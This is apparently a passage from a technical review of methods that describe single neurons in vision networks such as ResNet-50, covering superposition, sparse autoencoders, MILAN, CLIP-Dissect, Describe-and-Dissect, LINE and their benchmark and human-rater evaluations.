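The distinction matters for labelling, because SemanticLens averages the crops' numbers and picks the word closest to the average. The average of horses and keyboards may be close to neither. These measures also have two of the problems above. They depend on the top images, so they would probably miss the dogs of neuron 136. They also depend on how CLIP measures similarity, which may separate ocarinas from birdhouses even if the neuron responds to the holes in both.

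The two-choice test has the opposite weakness, because a neuron with two meanings can still score well. If some of the references show horses and others show keyboards, a person can correctly match a keyboard to them.

### Whether the single neuron is the right unit

All of these tests look for features in single neurons. Earlier experiments give some support for this, since neurons in AlexNet and ResNet-50 match labelled concepts more often than random mixtures of neurons do. But a network may represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own mixture of neurons, which is called superposition. Every neuron would then contribute to several features and look polysemantic, even though the features are simple.

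Klindt and colleagues looked for such mixtures in layer1 of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs. They used K-means clustering to group images with similar activations across the layer's 256 neurons, and treated the centre of each group as a mixture of neurons. They then scored each mixture, and each single neuron, by how similar its top five images were to one another. The mixtures scored higher, even when the researchers used only the lower-scoring half of the neurons, so neurons that look confusing individually can contain clear features in combination.

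Part of this advantage follows from the method. K-means groups images with similar activations across the whole layer, and such images are likely to resemble one another, whereas the top images for a single neuron need to share only one high activation. But the mixtures also did better in an automated two-choice test when Klindt and colleagues measured similarity by average colour or class label, so the advantage doesn't depend on one measure of similarity.

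A more common way to split neurons into features is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a larger set of units, with only a few active for any one image. Zimmermann and colleagues trained several on the 3 by 3 convolution in the third block of ResNet-50's layer2, with ten times as many units as the layer has neurons. The average machine interpretability score was 0.854 for the original neurons and between 0.892 and 0.922 for the autoencoders' units, and the sparser autoencoders mostly scored higher.

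But sparse autoencoders brought little improvement in a GoogLeNet layer that already scored 0.912, so they may help most where the original neurons are hard to understand. The ResNet-50 result comes from one layer and an automatic score, which doesn't measure how well the new units account for the network's output.

To show that a neuron has two meanings, it would help to test each one separately, for example with patch replacements like those in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons*. If a neuron responds to both snow and dogs, adding either one to an unrelated picture should raise its activation.

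*Complete or Sparse* proves that each neuron will represent exactly one underlying feature under certain conditions. These include activations that can't be negative, a pressure to keep them small, and exactly as many neurons as features. ResNet-50's final features, the 2,048 neurons in avgpool, meet the first condition because of the ReLU, and weight decay in training can provide the second. They don't meet the third, because in this theory a classifier with 1,000 classes can depend on at most 999 independent features. The proof therefore gives no reason to expect one feature per neuron in avgpool. Under different assumptions, in which each image contains only a few of many possible features, the theory predicts that the features are mixed across neurons but that sparse methods can recover them.

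Evidence from other networks suggests that single neurons with a clear meaning exist but may be a minority. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) compared independently trained transformers, which have a different design from ResNet-50. The vision models had up to 5 billion parameters. The researchers looked for pairs of neurons, one in each model, whose responses to the same images matched each other most closely. These shared neurons are more selective than the rest, especially in larger models. Their number grows roughly as the total number of neurons to the power of 0.5 to 0.7. At a power of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many shared neurons, so the proportion that are shared falls by about 60%.

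Dravid and colleagues explain this as features competing for a limited number of neurons. In their account, the most useful features get their own neurons and so appear in many models, while less useful features have to share. Untrained networks produced few matches and no such trend, so the pattern isn't just a by-product of comparing more neurons. If the same competition takes place in ResNet-50, some of its neurons would have one clear meaning and others would not, which is consistent with the wide range of scores in the two-choice test.

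Sparse features aren't always easy to understand either. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) tested how well 377 people understood sparse-autoencoder features from six vision transformers. Participants had to predict where in a new image a feature would be active and describe what it represents. Features from general-purpose models such as CLIP and DINOv2 were consistently harder to understand than those from ordinary classifiers of the same size. How well a model performed on other tasks was unrelated to how understandable its features were.

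## Methods that write descriptions of neurons

Network Dissection can label thousands of neurons automatically, but only with concepts that people have marked in the Broden dataset's images. Later methods each remove some limitation of an earlier one, though they usually introduce another. Some write free-form phrases, some choose from much longer word lists, and some test candidate descriptions on newly generated images.

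### MILAN

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) starts with a neuron in a scene classifier that is active on grass near animals but not on other grass. No single Broden label fits this neuron, and a logical formula doesn't either, because "grass AND animal" covers only pixels that are both. The paper's method, MILAN, describes neurons in ordinary phrases by imitating the way people describe them.

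MILAN represents a neuron by its 15 top-activating images, each with a mask marking the region where the activation exceeds the neuron's 99th percentile. To learn how people describe such sets, the researchers took about 20,000 neurons from seven networks and had three people per neuron write down what the marked regions had in common. Two of the networks were ResNet-152s, but none was a ResNet-50, so MILAN has to apply what it learned from other networks to ResNet-50's neurons.

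The researchers trained two models on these descriptions. A captioning model estimates p(d | E), the probability that a person would write description d for the set of regions E. A language model estimates p(d), the probability that a person would write d for any neuron at all. MILAN combines them into one score:

score(d) = log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

The second term favours specific phrases over generic ones. Suppose the captioning model gives "animals" a probability of 0.10 and "dog faces" 0.08, while their general probabilities are 0.05 and 0.001. With λ = 0.2, the value MILAN uses, "animals" scores −1.70 and "dog faces" scores higher, at −1.14. A much larger λ would also penalise common words such as "the" and produce clumsy phrases. The captioning model generates up to 50 likely descriptions, and MILAN returns the one with the highest score.

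Free-text descriptions can be searched to find neurons that respond to a particular topic. Hernandez and colleagues used MILAN to describe neurons in 12 classifiers trained on a version of ImageNet with blurred faces. They searched the descriptions for words such as "face" and "nose" and checked the matching neurons by eye. They found 142 neurons that respond to human faces, compared with 213 in the same designs trained on ordinary ImageNet, so blurring had reduced the number by a third.

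MILAN makes mistakes when a neuron differs from those in its training data. For an AlexNet neuron that responds to brass instruments among other yellow and green things, it wrote "noodle dishes". It can also be vague, as when it described a neuron for sea life as "similar color patterns". For a neuron that responds to crowds, it wrote "athletes", which describes the surroundings instead of the marked region.

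Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) point out in *CoSy* that MILAN's dependence on a specially collected dataset limits where it can be used. Oikarinen and Weng found that in layer4 of ResNet-50, a version of MILAN trained only on neurons from scene classifiers did poorly on neurons that respond to things like spiders. Filling such gaps requires new descriptions from people, which are slow to collect and often inconsistent, since three people may describe the same neuron in three ways.

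### CLIP-Dissect

CLIP-Dissect describes neurons without needing descriptions written by people. It uses CLIP, a model that converts images and texts into lists of numbers. CLIP is trained to make an image's list and a text's list similar when the text fits the image, so the dot product of the two lists measures the fit.

The method takes a network, a set of images and a list of words, and the images need no labels. Oikarinen and Weng mostly used the 20,000 most common English words. The procedure has three steps:

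1. CLIP scores every image against every word. The scores form a matrix with one row per image and one column per word, so 50,000 images and 20,000 words give a billion scores. The matrix doesn't depend on the network, which means that CLIP has to do this work only once for any number of neurons.
2. The network processes the same images, and the method records the neuron's mean activation for each.
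3. The method compares these activations with every column of the matrix. The word whose column fits best becomes the label.

The choice of comparison strongly affects the labels. Labels chosen by cosine similarity, a standard way to compare two lists of numbers, adequately described only one of eight example neurons. Oikarinen and Weng suspect that cosine similarity gives too much weight to images that hardly activate the neuron. Their preferred measure, SoftWPMI, focuses on the images that activate the neuron most and, like MILAN's score, penalises words that fit any image.

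To calculate it, the method first converts each row of the matrix into probabilities p(t | x) that add up to 1 over all the words t for an image x. The score for a word is then

score(t) = Σ log(1 + m(x) · (p(t | x) − 1)) − λ log p(t)

Here m(x) is the degree to which image x counts as one of the neuron's top images. It is 0.998 for the image with the highest activation, falls steadily to 0.97 for the 100th, and is 0 for all the others. An image with m = 0 contributes log 1, which is 0. If m were exactly 1, the contribution would be log p(t | x), and one image that doesn't fit the word at all could make the score extremely low. With m = 0.97, the contribution can't fall below log 0.03, or −3.5, which limits how much a single mismatch can lower the score.

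The higher-ranked images among the 100 count more. When 20,000 words share a total probability of 1, the average probability is 0.00005. At values that small, a slight increase in a word's probability for the top image adds about 15 times as much to the score as the same increase for the 100th. The top ten images together have about a third of the influence.

In the second term, p(t) is an estimate of how well the word fits the top images of an average neuron in the same layer, and λ is 1. A word such as "photo" would gain little, because it fits every neuron's images. A neuron's label therefore depends partly on the other neurons in its layer.

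Because CLIP-Dissect always picks a best word, it also labels neurons that nobody understands. It labelled one conv1 neuron in ResNet-152 "music", although neither people nor MILAN could find a clear concept for it. Oikarinen and Weng suggest treating a neuron as interpretable only if its score is above 0.16, a cutoff they chose using human ratings. In ResNet-50, 77.8% of the neurons pass.

Many neurons also need more than one word to describe them. Oikarinen and Weng tried two-word labels, but 20,000 words form about 200 million pairs. They therefore combined only the 100 best single words for each neuron, which gives at most a few thousand candidates. The first results were promising but inconsistent. CLIP may also work poorly on specialised pictures, such as astronomical images, in which case a better model can replace it without changing the method.

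### FALCON and INVERT

CLIP-Dissect compares whole images with words, so it ignores where in an image the neuron is active. FALCON, which Neha Kalibhat and colleagues introduced in 2023, takes the images that activate the neuron most, crops each to its most relevant region, and uses CLIP to match the crops with text from a large collection of captions. It also looks for similar images that barely activate the neuron. If grass appears in both groups, the neuron probably doesn't respond to grass.

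Bai and colleagues point out that cropping makes FALCON favour local details, so it can overlook concepts that only the whole picture shows, such as a type of scene. Its descriptions are single words or sets of words instead of sentences. According to *LINE*, FALCON works only with certain kinds of network structure because of the tool it uses to find the regions.

INVERT, by Kirill Bykov and colleagues, returns to labelled images but needs labels only for whole images, which take much less work to collect than Broden's pixel labels. For each concept, it calculates an AUC, which measures how well the neuron's activation separates images with the concept from images without it. Suppose two geyser images have activations of 5 and 1, and three other images have 3, 2 and 0. There are six ways to pair a geyser image with one of the others, and the geyser image has the higher activation in four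 of them, so the AUC for "geyser" is 4/6, or 0.67.

INVERT labels the neuron with the concept that has the highest AUC. It can also join several concepts with logical operators, as in the compositional explanations of Mu and Andreas. Unlike Network Dissection, it doesn't need an activation threshold, because the AUC compares images across the neuron's whole range of activations. But it is still limited to labelled concepts, and many of its labels for ResNet-50 neurons are broad categories such as "bird of prey".

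### Describe-and-Dissect

Describe-and-Dissect, by Bai and colleagues, describes neurons in free-form phrases, as MILAN does, but without training a new model. It combines three existing models: the image captioner BLIP, the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the text-to-image generator Stable Diffusion.

The method first crops each top image by picking the threshold that best separates high values in the activation map from low ones, drawing boxes around the high regions and cutting them out. It adds these crops to the probing set alongside the original photographs, so the next step can use both. Full photographs help when a crop is too small to recognise, but they can also reintroduce objects that cropping was meant to exclude.

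For example, the crops for layer1 neuron 64 suggest "blue", while the full photographs suggest "aquatic", which Bai and colleagues consider the better description. But a layer1 patch is too small to show much of an underwater scene, so "blue" may be closer to what activates the neuron.

BLIP then captions each of the images that activate the neuron most, and GPT-3.5 Turbo shortens the captions and summarises what most of them share. It does this five times to produce five candidate descriptions. Without the summarising step, the method described a neuron that responds to orange as "pile of oranges", which fitted just one of the images.

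The instructions to the language model include two examples of good answers, one of which is "red-themed scenes". Many descriptions of ResNet-50's early neurons follow the same pattern, such as "green-themed imagery", "blue-themed designs" and "yellow-themed flora and patterns". The model probably copied the word "themed" from the example, and perhaps also the tendency to mention scenes when naming the colour would be enough.

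In the last step, the method tests the candidates on the neuron. Stable Diffusion generates ten images for each candidate, and the network processes all 50. The method ranks the images by activation and compares the candidates by the squared ranks of their five best images. It then calculates

score = (5 − r) · s

where r is the candidate's place among the five, from 1 to 5, and s is the average similarity between its generated images and the neuron's original top images, as measured by CLIP. The candidate in last place always scores 0. The one in first place doesn't always win. If it has a similarity of 0.60, it scores 4 × 0.60 = 2.40, and a second-placed candidate with a similarity of 0.85 beats it with 3 × 0.85 = 2.55. The method can therefore prefer a description whose images look right over one whose images activate the neuron more.

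This step can make a description more specific. For layer2 neuron 312, the test replaced the first candidate, "visual elements", with "colorful festive settings". Bai and colleagues can also keep several candidates for a neuron with more than one meaning, provided that the candidates aren't too similar according to CLIP.

Describe-and-Dissect captions images before looking for what they have in common, so it misses anything the captions leave out. For example, layer4 neuron 1880 seems to respond to patterns of lines, but the captions describe the plants and other natural things that the lines belong to. A better captioning model doesn't necessarily solve this. Replacing BLIP with its successor, BLIP-2, gave mostly similar results, but BLIP-2 missed some simple patterns in early layers that BLIP had caught.

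*LINE* objects more strongly that cropping produces misleading pictures and leads the captioning model to write vague descriptions such as "various perched creatures". However, Bai and colleagues show examples in which cropping removed irrelevant objects and improved the candidates. Cropping may help with some neurons and not others, because it removes useful context along with irrelevant objects.

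### LINE

Describe-and-Dissect tests its five candidate descriptions only once and selects one, even if all are poor. LINE uses its test results to propose better candidates and repeats the process.

LINE starts by measuring the neuron's average activation for 50 photographs from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. It puts the five class names with the highest averages and five random ones on a scoreboard. A language model, Llama 3.1 8B, takes the scoreboard as input and proposes a new concept of one to three words. An image generator makes five pictures of the concept with varied angles and lighting, and the neuron's mean activation for these pictures becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds, LINE prompts the language model to summarise the top three concepts in one phrase, and scores this phrase as well. The concept with the highest score becomes the label.

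For neuron 1255 in the avgpool layer of the Places365-trained ResNet-50, for example, the search's scoreboard began with "pool table" (0.88), "dumbbell", "barbell" and "parallel bars", followed by six weaker concepts such as "beer glass".

| Round | Proposed concept | Mean activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | parallel bars | 0.35 |
| 2 | flat surface | 0.11 |
| 3 | weightlifting | 1.46 |
| 4 | bar | 0.10 |
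| 5 | weighted axis | 0.16 |
| 6 | iron | 0.23 |
| 7 | heavy bar | 0.18 |
| 8 | dumbbell | 0.72 |
| 9 | barbell | 0.62 |
| 10 | weight bar | 0.64 |
| Summary | table-based exercise | 0.66 |

In round 2, the language model followed up "pool table" by proposing "flat surface", which scored low. In round 3, it proposed "weightlifting", the final label, because several of the best concepts involve weights. The remaining rounds added little, since three of the ten proposals were already on the scoreboard and most of the others were variations on weights and bars. The model returned to the pool table only in the summary step, with "table-based exercise". *LINE* acknowledges that concentrating on the highest-scoring idea can make the search miss other things that the neuron responds to.

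Small differences in score can decide a neuron's label. For Places365 neuron 1270, "marsh bird species" scored 2.27, "dowitcher" 2.24 and "marsh bird" 2.22. Each score is an average over only five pictures, so a different set could easily change the order. These three labels mean nearly the same thing, but for a neuron with several meanings, a similar gap could decide which meaning the label describes.

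LINE also depends on what the image generator can depict. A phrase like "weighted axis" is hard to depict, so its low score may be due as much to poor images as to a poor match with the neuron. The same problem would affect specialised subjects such as medical images.

Two other methods, DiffExplainer and DEXTER (both 2025), also use an image generator to find what activates a neuron. They calculate how changing the generator's text prompt would alter the activation, then adjust the prompt to raise it. This requires access to the calculations inside both the generator and the classifier, whereas LINE needs only the neuron's activations. *LINE* reports that DiffExplainer often reached higher activations than its own method, but partly through visual noise that people can't interpret.

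### Agents that choose their own experiments

LINE follows the same routine in every round. In MAIA, which Tamar Rott Shaham and colleagues introduced in 2024, a language model that can also process images instead chooses each step. The model has tools for finding the images that activate a neuron most, generating new images and editing existing ones. OpenMAIA (2025) is a version built from open-source models.

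Planning its own experiments should help an agent describe neurons that respond to a combination of things. For neuron 1255, an agent could generate images of a gym without people, a barbell on an empty floor and a person lifting a suitcase. It could then remove the barbell from a real photograph and measure the change in the neuron's activation. LINE can score each of these scenes as a separate concept, but it can't edit one part of an image while keeping the rest the same.

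*LINE* criticises such agents as complex and harder to interpret, though it proposes a rival method, which could bias the comparison. An agent can take different steps for every neuron, which makes two descriptions harder to compare. An unreliable tool, such as an image editor, could also lead the agent to a wrong conclusion.

### Running time

Methods that generate images take far longer than those that only compare existing images. Oikarinen and Weng timed four methods on conv1 and the ends of the four stages of ResNet-50, all on the same graphics processor. CLIP-Dissect took 3 minutes 50 seconds, MILAN 55 minutes 30 seconds, Network Dissection over 4 hours and compositional explanations well over 14 hours. Dividing these times by the 3,904 neurons in those layers gives the first four rows of the table. The last two rows use the average times per neuron from Bai and colleagues and *LINE*.

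| Method | Time per neuron | Time for 3,904 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.06 seconds | 4 minutes |
| MILAN | 0.85 seconds | 56 minutes |
| Network Dissection | over 3.7 seconds | over 4 hours |
| Compositional explanations | over 13 seconds | over 14 hours |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 39 seconds | 42 hours |
| LINE | 411 seconds | 19 days |

LINE ran on newer and faster processors than the other methods, so the table understates how much more computation it needs. Generating images takes 88% of its running time, and a faster generator or fewer rounds would shorten this. Bai and colleagues had not optimised their code for speed either. Even so, describing every neuron in a large network is practical with CLIP-Dissect but takes a lot of computation with LINE, which is better suited to studying selected neurons closely.

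### One neuron, several labels

*LINE* reports labels from three methods for neuron 1277 in the avgpool layer of the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50. The paper's own method, LINE, gives "geyser", CLIP-Dissect gives "fountains" and INVERT gives "pot".

"Geyser" and "fountains" probably describe the same response. LINE starts from ImageNet's class names, which include "geyser", while CLIP-Dissect selects from common English words, of which "fountains" may be the closest. The methods also score concepts differently. LINE searches for the concept with the highest mean activation, which favours a narrow concept that activates the neuron very strongly. CLIP-Dissect selects a word that fits the neuron's top photographs better than it fits those of other neurons.

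INVERT compares images across the neuron's whole range, and most of those images activate it weakly or moderately. Its label can therefore describe a part of the range that the other two methods ignore. Alternatively, all three labels may reflect a shared feature that is in none of them, such as white steam or spray. That would link geysers, fountains and cooking pots, and perhaps the oxygen masks that came second in LINE's search. This is a guess, and ImageNet's "pot" class shows flowerpots, which fit it less well.

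Neuron 1364 in the same layer is a similar case. It is unrelated to the Places365 neuron with the same number. LINE labels it "peacock", with "bottlecap" a close second, and CLIP-Dissect labels it "buttons". A peacock's tail has round eyespots, so all three labels involve small round shapes. INVERT's label, "toy dog", fits less obviously. LINE's summary step produced "iridescence", which scored 0.88, compared with 3.32 for "peacock". Shininess alone is therefore probably not what activates the neuron, unless the generator made poor pictures of it.

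Different methods can also describe the same feature in words that seem to disagree. For layer1 neuron 13, Bai and colleagues list "dark-themed imagery" from Describe-and-Dissect, "darkness" from CLIP-Dissect, the colour black from Network Dissection and "nothing" from MILAN. The first three mean the same thing. MILAN's answer would fit too if the people who described neurons for its training wrote "nothing" when the marked regions were black. Comparing only the wording would count it as a complete disagreement.

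### How the probing set and the vocabulary change a label

The label CLIP-Dissect gives a neuron can change with the images and word list used. Oikarinen and Weng measured this on ResNet-50's 1,000 fc neurons, for which the correct label is the name of the class. They varied both and used a language model to score how similar the labels were to the class names, with identical texts scoring 1.

| Probing images | Vocabulary | Average similarity to the class name |
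|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | Broden's concepts | 0.42 |
| ImageNet validation | 3,000 words | 0.42 |
| ImageNet validation | 10,000 words | 0.47 |
| ImageNet validation | 20,000 words | 0.53 |
| ImageNet validation | ImageNet class names | 0.97 |
| Broden | 20,000 words | 0.39 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20,000 words | 0.37 |
| ImageNet validation and Broden | 20,000 words | 0.52 |

The labels are nearly perfect when the vocabulary is ImageNet's class names, which contain the right answers, but nobody has such a list for hidden neurons. Among general word lists, longer ones give better labels. The choice of images also makes a substantial difference, and images similar to the training data work best. Adding Broden to the ImageNet images barely changed the result, perhaps because its images rarely displace the ImageNet photographs at the top of an fc neuron's ranking.

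CLIP-Dissect can sometimes name a thing that no probing image shows. Using images from CIFAR-100, which has no dog or bird classes, it found the right breed for 46 of 118 dog neurons and the right species for 22 of 59 bird neurons. It identified two kinds of heron from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs, presumably because ResNet-50 and CLIP both responded to these pictures slightly as they do to herons. Network Dissection can't do this, because a concept absent from the images has an IoU of 0. A captioning method is also unlikely to mention a bird that isn't in the picture.

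The effect of the probing images is harder to measure for hidden neurons, but it is sometimes visible in the labels. Bai and colleagues show that CLIP-Dissect labels layer1 neuron 108 "shark" when CIFAR-100 is the probing set. Describe-and-Dissect labels it "blue-themed oceanic scenes", and Network Dissection, which uses Broden, labels it as a snowy mountain. A response to blue water and blue sky would explain all three labels. CIFAR-100 has a shark class, so a method that labels the blue pictures by the objects in them is likely to produce "shark".

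A small change to the probing set could change a neuron's label. SoftWPMI uses only 100 images per neuron, so adding 100 photographs that activate the neuron more than all the existing ones would replace every image used to label it. In a collection of 50,000, that is an increase of 0.2%. This could happen by accident when someone adds a specialised dataset, or on purpose if someone wanted to hide what a neuron responds to.

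Two methods that start with the same set of images may describe different images from it, because they rank them differently. MILAN's human descriptions are based on images ranked by the maximum of the neuron's activation map, while CLIP-Dissect and Describe-and-Dissect usually rank images by the mean, which gives less weight to small objects.

LINE depends less on a probing set because it makes most of its own images, but its starting vocabulary still affects the result. Across the networks in *LINE*, the language model supplied the winning label for an average of 25% of neurons, and the other labels were ImageNet class names from the initial scoreboard. When the researchers started with a random tenth of the class names, the language model's share rose to as much as 58%. The labels became somewhat worse, and the AUC for separating generated pictures of the label from ordinary photographs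 fell by up to 0.06.

The search can partly make up for poor starting concepts, but if none of them activates the neuron much, their scores give the language model little to reason from. In an adversarially trained ResNet-50, LINE labelled one neuron "graduation attire", and LINE's pictures activated the neuron less than those of a rival method. *LINE* attributes this partly to the initial class names, which were unrelated to the feature the neuron detects.

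## Testing descriptions on output neurons and with human raters

When three methods label the same hidden neuron in ResNet-50 "geyser", "fountains" and "pot", there is no known correct description to check the labels against. Researchers have mostly tested the methods on the 1,000 output (fc) neurons instead, whose meanings are known, or asked people whether a hidden neuron's description fits the images that activate it.

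### Comparing labels with class names

The correct label for an fc neuron is its class name, but counting only exact matches would be too strict, since "seals" is a much better label for the sea lion neuron than "furniture". Oikarinen and Weng therefore measured how close each label was to the class name in meaning. A text-embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, u and v:

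similarity = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Oikarinen and Weng used two embedding models, mpnet and CLIP's text encoder, and averaged the scores over all the fc neurons of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50. Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) ran the same test in *Describe-and-Dissect*, an early version of the paper that introduced the method of that name.

| Method | Similarity by mpnet | Similarity by CLIP |
|---|---|---|
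| CLIP-Dissect | 0.526 | 0.790 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.459 | 0.760 |
| Network Dissection | 0.295 | 0.693 |
| MILAN | 0.279 | 0.708 |

Bai and colleagues compared their method only with MILAN. They considered it unfair to compare it with CLIP-Dissect or Network Dissection, because those methods use a fixed vocabulary that can include the class name or something close to it.

The two embedding models give different methods the lowest score, and their scales are very different. The gap between the best and worst methods is 0.25 with mpnet and 0.10 with CLIP. A similarity of 0.7 means little unless you know which model produced it and how other methods scored.

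Network Dissection's low score is partly due to its vocabulary, since Broden lacks most of ImageNet's class names. A ResNet-18 trained on Places365 allows a fairer comparison, because 267 of its 365 class names are in Broden. Network Dissection gave exactly the right name to 43.8% of the output neurons for those 267 classes. CLIP-Dissect, using the same images and vocabulary but not the image labels, got 58.1% right.

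Replacing the language model in Describe-and-Dissect may improve its labels, but the evidence is inconsistent. On 26 fc neurons, mpnet similarity was 0.14 with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.45 with GPT-4 Turbo and 0.47 with Llama 2. But the GPT-3.5 version scored 0.459 over all 1,000 fc neurons. The gap between 0.14 and 0.459 is too large for ordinary sampling variation, so the two tests probably differed in some other way.

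### When the vocabulary contains the answer

If the vocabulary consists of the 1,000 class names, every label is simply right or wrong, and guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. Oikarinen and Weng used this version of the test to compare four ways of matching a neuron's activations with CLIP's scores:

| Measure | CIFAR-100 images | Broden images | ImageNet validation images |
|---|---|---|---|
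| Cosine similarity | 8.5% | 5.7% | 15.9% |
| Rank reorder | 36.3% | 57.5% | 89.8% |
| WPMI | 23.8% | 47.1% | 87.0% |
| SoftWPMI | 46.2% | 70.5% | 95.0% |

Rank reorder checks whether the activations and CLIP's scores put the images in the same order. WPMI is a simpler form of SoftWPMI that gives equal weight to the top 28 images and ignores the rest.

The 95% is more impressive given that at least half the images used to choose each label belong to other classes. SoftWPMI uses the 100 images that activate the neuron most, and the validation set has only 50 images of each class.

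However, Oikarinen and Weng chose SoftWPMI because it did best in this comparison, and they tuned WPMI's settings on the same fc neurons. This gave CLIP-Dissect an advantage over Network Dissection and MILAN, which nobody had tuned for the test. The advantage is probably small, because there were few settings to choose and the test covered 1,000 neurons.

### Correct names for things missing from the images

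For the CIFAR-100 column, CLIP-Dissect labelled the dog and bird neurons without seeing any dogs or birds. It got 39% of the dog breeds and 37% of the bird species right, not far below the 46.2% for all classes. Most other ImageNet classes are also missing from CIFAR-100, so CLIP-Dissect usually had to name a class from pictures of other things.

For example, CLIP probably scores a photograph of a wolf higher for "husky" than for "pug". If ResNet-50's husky neuron also responds a little more to photographs of wolves than to most others, "husky" can score highest among the candidate descriptions.

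The result is thus partly a test of CLIP, which must already be able to recognize the breeds and must match ResNet-50 on which pictures are similar. CLIP-Dissect named 72 of the 118 breeds wrongly, and each wrong name was as specific as a correct one. Such errors are harder to catch in hidden neurons, because only fc neurons have a class list to check the names against. A very specific label for a hidden neuron may describe something that none of the probing images shows.

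### From output neurons to hidden ones

Good results on fc neurons may not carry over to hidden neurons. Training pushes each fc neuron to respond to one named class, while a hidden neuron may respond to a pattern with no name or to several unrelated things. CLIP-Dissect's mistakes in early layers, such as "zebra" for a neuron that probably detects stripes, come from a bias toward nameable objects. On fc neurons, where the right answer is an ImageNet class, that bias can only help. LINE would have an even bigger advantage there, because its search starts from the ImageNet class names.

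Oikarinen and Weng also tested labels for hidden neurons, using the label of each image's most influential avgpool neuron to predict the image's class. CLIP-Dissect's labels did best, but they gave the right class for only about 10% of images. Oikarinen and Weng did not expect high accuracy, because the most influential neuron often represents something other than the class. For example, if a neuron correctly labelled "cart" was the most influential one for an image of an ox, the prediction would be counted as wrong.

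The test also favours specific labels over general ones. If a neuron responds to all dogs, "dog" is the right label, but it can't be used to tell which of 118 breeds is in the picture. MILAN tends to write general phrases, which will lower its score here even where the phrases are correct. The ranking is some evidence that CLIP-Dissect's labels are more informative, but the percentages don't measure how many labels are right.

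Researchers can also compare automatic labels with descriptions that people wrote. The human descriptions behind MILAN include none for ResNet-50, so Bai and colleagues made the comparison on 103 neurons from an ImageNet-trained ResNet-152, keeping only neurons for which at least two of the three human descriptions were similar. As a check, they also gave every neuron the same meaningless label, "depictions".

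| Label compared with the human descriptions | Similarity by mpnet | Similarity by CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| "depictions" for every neuron | 0.250 | 0.786 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.197 | 0.739 |
| MILAN | 0.139 | 0.770 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.109 | 0.777 |
| Human descriptions of the same neuron, compared with one another | 0.122 | 0.788 |

"Depictions" beat all three methods by both measures. By mpnet, it was closer to the human descriptions than they were to one another. Bai and colleagues conclude that the human descriptions are too inconsistent to serve as a reference. The result also gives some reason to doubt text similarity as a measure, since a vague word can be moderately close to almost anything. Class names are more specific than these descriptions, so the fc test is probably less affected, but the same check would be useful there.

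### Asking people about the top images

Raters can judge a description instead of writing one. Oikarinen and Weng had two evaluators score CLIP-Dissect's labels. For each neuron, the evaluators saw the ten images that activated it most and rated the label "yes", "maybe" or "no". "Maybe" counted as half a point and was used for labels that fitted about half the images or were slightly wrong or too general.

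In a larger study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, three raters judged each label on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). This study covered 200 random neurons per layer, or all 64 in conv1. The ResNet-50 results were:

| Study | conv1 | layer1 | layer2 | layer3 | layer4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two evaluators (0 to 1) | 0.815 | 0.670 | 0.550 | 0.640 | 0.695 |
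| Crowd raters (1 to 5) | 3.90 | 3.48 | 3.41 | 3.38 | 3.50 |

Conv1 scored well above the other layers in both studies. The dip in the middle layers is less certain. The evaluators scored layer2 lowest, while the crowd scored layer3 lowest, and the crowd's averages for layer1 to layer4 are within 0.12 of one another. With 50 neurons per layer, a difference of 0.05 between two of the evaluators' averages could easily be chance.

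The two evaluators gave the same answer for 68.4% of neurons across ResNet-50 and a ResNet-18. Most disagreements were between "maybe" and one of the other answers. One evaluator chose "yes" and the other "no" for only 2.4% of neurons.

The crowd was less reliable. As a check, Oikarinen and Weng gave ten neurons per layer a label picked at random from the vocabulary. These labels received an average rating of 2.61, although a random word should almost never fit. Some raters may have clicked without looking, and others may have avoided the bottom of the scale. The rating of 3.50 for layer4 should therefore be compared with 2.61 rather than 1. It is 0.89 points above the random labels, and a perfect set of labels could be at most 2.39 points above them.

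### Where the 77.8% comes from

Oikarinen and Weng used the two evaluators' scores to estimate that 77.8% of ResNet-50's neurons are interpretable. The labels averaged 0.655 across both networks. Oikarinen and Weng set their cutoff at a SoftWPMI score of 0.16, the lowest at which the neurons above it averaged at least 0.75 from the evaluators. In ResNet-18, 69.7% of neurons pass the same cutoff.

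The percentage therefore depends on the choice of 0.75. A stricter target would have made fewer neurons interpretable. Passing the cutoff also doesn't mean that a neuron's label is right, because an average of 0.75 leaves room for many partial matches and some failures. Neurons below the cutoff still averaged 0.526, so many of the "uninterpretable" neurons had labels that the evaluators at least partly accepted. (To four decimal places, this is the same number as CLIP-Dissect's similarity score on the fc neurons, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.)

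If these averages are right, only about 58% of the neurons that the evaluators judged passed the cutoff (0.58 × 0.75 + 0.42 × 0.526 ≈ 0.655), well below 77.8%. This may be because the evaluators saw the same number of neurons from every layer, whereas layer4 contains more than half of the neurons in the five layers combined. Whatever the reason, 77.8% is better understood as the share of neurons with a reasonably high CLIP-Dissect score than as the share that people can understand.

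### Four descriptions side by side

Bai and colleagues tested descriptions of 200 random neurons per layer with crowd raters. For each neuron, three raters saw the ten images that activated it most, next to descriptions from four methods at once. They rated each description and then picked the best one.

| Method | layer1 | layer2 | layer3 | layer4 | Picked as best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe-and-Dissect | 4.16 | 4.07 | 4.14 | 4.21 | 50–53% |
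| CLIP-Dissect | 3.63 | 3.55 | 3.66 | 3.82 | 19–26% |
| MILAN | 3.41 | 3.12 | 2.96 | 3.34 | 12–14% |
| Network Dissection | 3.41 | 3.14 | 3.04 | 2.97 | 11–15% |

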